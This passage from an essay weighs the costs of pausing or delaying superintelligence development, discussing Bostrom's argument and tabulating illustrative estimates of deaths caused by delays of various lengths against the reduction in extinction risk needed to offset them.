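Bostrom's paper, which came out before that essay, argues against giving up superintelligence forever. People who never build it aren't safe either, because everyone now alive will die of something else. On his numbers, people alive today should prefer giving it up forever only if launching it is more than 97 percent likely to kill them. This isn't an argument against a slowdown of several years, which his model sometimes recommends.

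The reply also leaves out people who don't exist yet. If extinction would prevent countless future lives, even a small reduction in its probability could justify a very long delay. Bostrom made that argument in 2003, but in the new paper he leaves this perspective for later work. So he and Häggström may disagree partly about whose lives to count.

They disagree less about a leading company that slows down on its own. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. He is warier of government-imposed pauses. If one comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. If it exempts national security, the work may move to the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause. AI could then advance suddenly when the pause ends, leaving people less time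 to adapt. A short pause could also become the permanent halt he warns of.

The AI Futures Project's plan is more exposed to these dangers than Anthropic's 14-day wait because it relies on governments and an international agreement. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these dangers is, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Deaths during a 90-day delay

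The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. At 170,000 deaths a day, 15.3 million people die in 90 days. Suppose that a future AI system would lead to treatments that prevent half of all deaths, and that pass-through, the share of the frontier delay that reaches patients, is 0.3. A 90-day frontier delay would then cost

170,000 × 90 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2.3 million lives

If the one-for-one claim were true, the delay would lead to 7.7 million deaths. Even the lower figure is very large. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would cause 8.3 billion deaths, so even using the lower figure, the delay would have to reduce the probability of such a catastrophe by 0.028 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,600, to prevent as many deaths as it caused, on average.

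The table shows how large a reduction in risk would offset the deaths under different assumptions. Unless a row lists a different value, the frontier delay is 90 days, the treatments prevent half of deaths, and pass-through is 0.3.

| Case | Lives lost | Offsetting fall in the risk (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting assumptions | 2.3 million | 0.028 |
| Pass-through of 0.05 | 0.4 million | 0.005 |
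| Pass-through of 1 (one-for-one) | 7.7 million | 0.09 |
| Treatments prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.5 million | 0.006 |
| Treatments prevent all deaths | 4.6 million | 0.055 |
| 14-day research wait (4 weeks' frontier delay) | 0.7 million | 0.009 |
| 60-to-90-day research wait (3.5 to 5 months) | 2.7 to 3.9 million | 0.033 to 0.047 |
| Five-year frontier delay | 47 million | 0.56 |
| Five-year frontier delay, pass-through of 0.8 | 124 million | 1.5 |

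For the five-year delay, the last row is probably more realistic than the one above it, because more of the other obstacles would be gone by the time a long delay ended. Under the starting assumptions, if Anthropic's postponement of pretraining set the whole frontier back by two or three days, between 50,000 and 80,000 more people would die.

Counting years of life instead of lives makes the 90-day delay look less harmful, because the people who die in any given period are older than average. If each person saved by the treatments would live another 15 years, and the victims of a catastrophe would have lived another 40 on average, the delay would lose 34 million life-years and the catastrophe 332 billion. The delay would make up for its loss if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points.

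If treatments could let people live another 1,400 years, a person's current age would hardly affect how many years they lost by dying. The treatments would have to prevent nearly all deaths, so the delay would lead to about 4.6 million deaths. Each of these people would lose 1,400 years, but so would nearly everyone who died in a catastrophe. The delay would therefore have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.055 percentage points to offset the loss, the same as when counting lives. Counting 1,400 lost years for each patient but only 40 for each catastrophe victim would raise that figure to almost 2 points, but this would be a mistake if the victims could otherwise have had the same treatments.

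Whether a 90-day delay would lower the risk enough to offset the deaths it causes depends on what safety researchers achieve in that time. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. If the risk starts at 5 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, 90 days would lower it by 0.13 percentage points, which would more than offset the deaths even if the one-for-one claim is true. If it falls by only a hundredth of its value each year, 90 days would lower it by 0.012 points, and the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented unless pass-through was below about 0.13.
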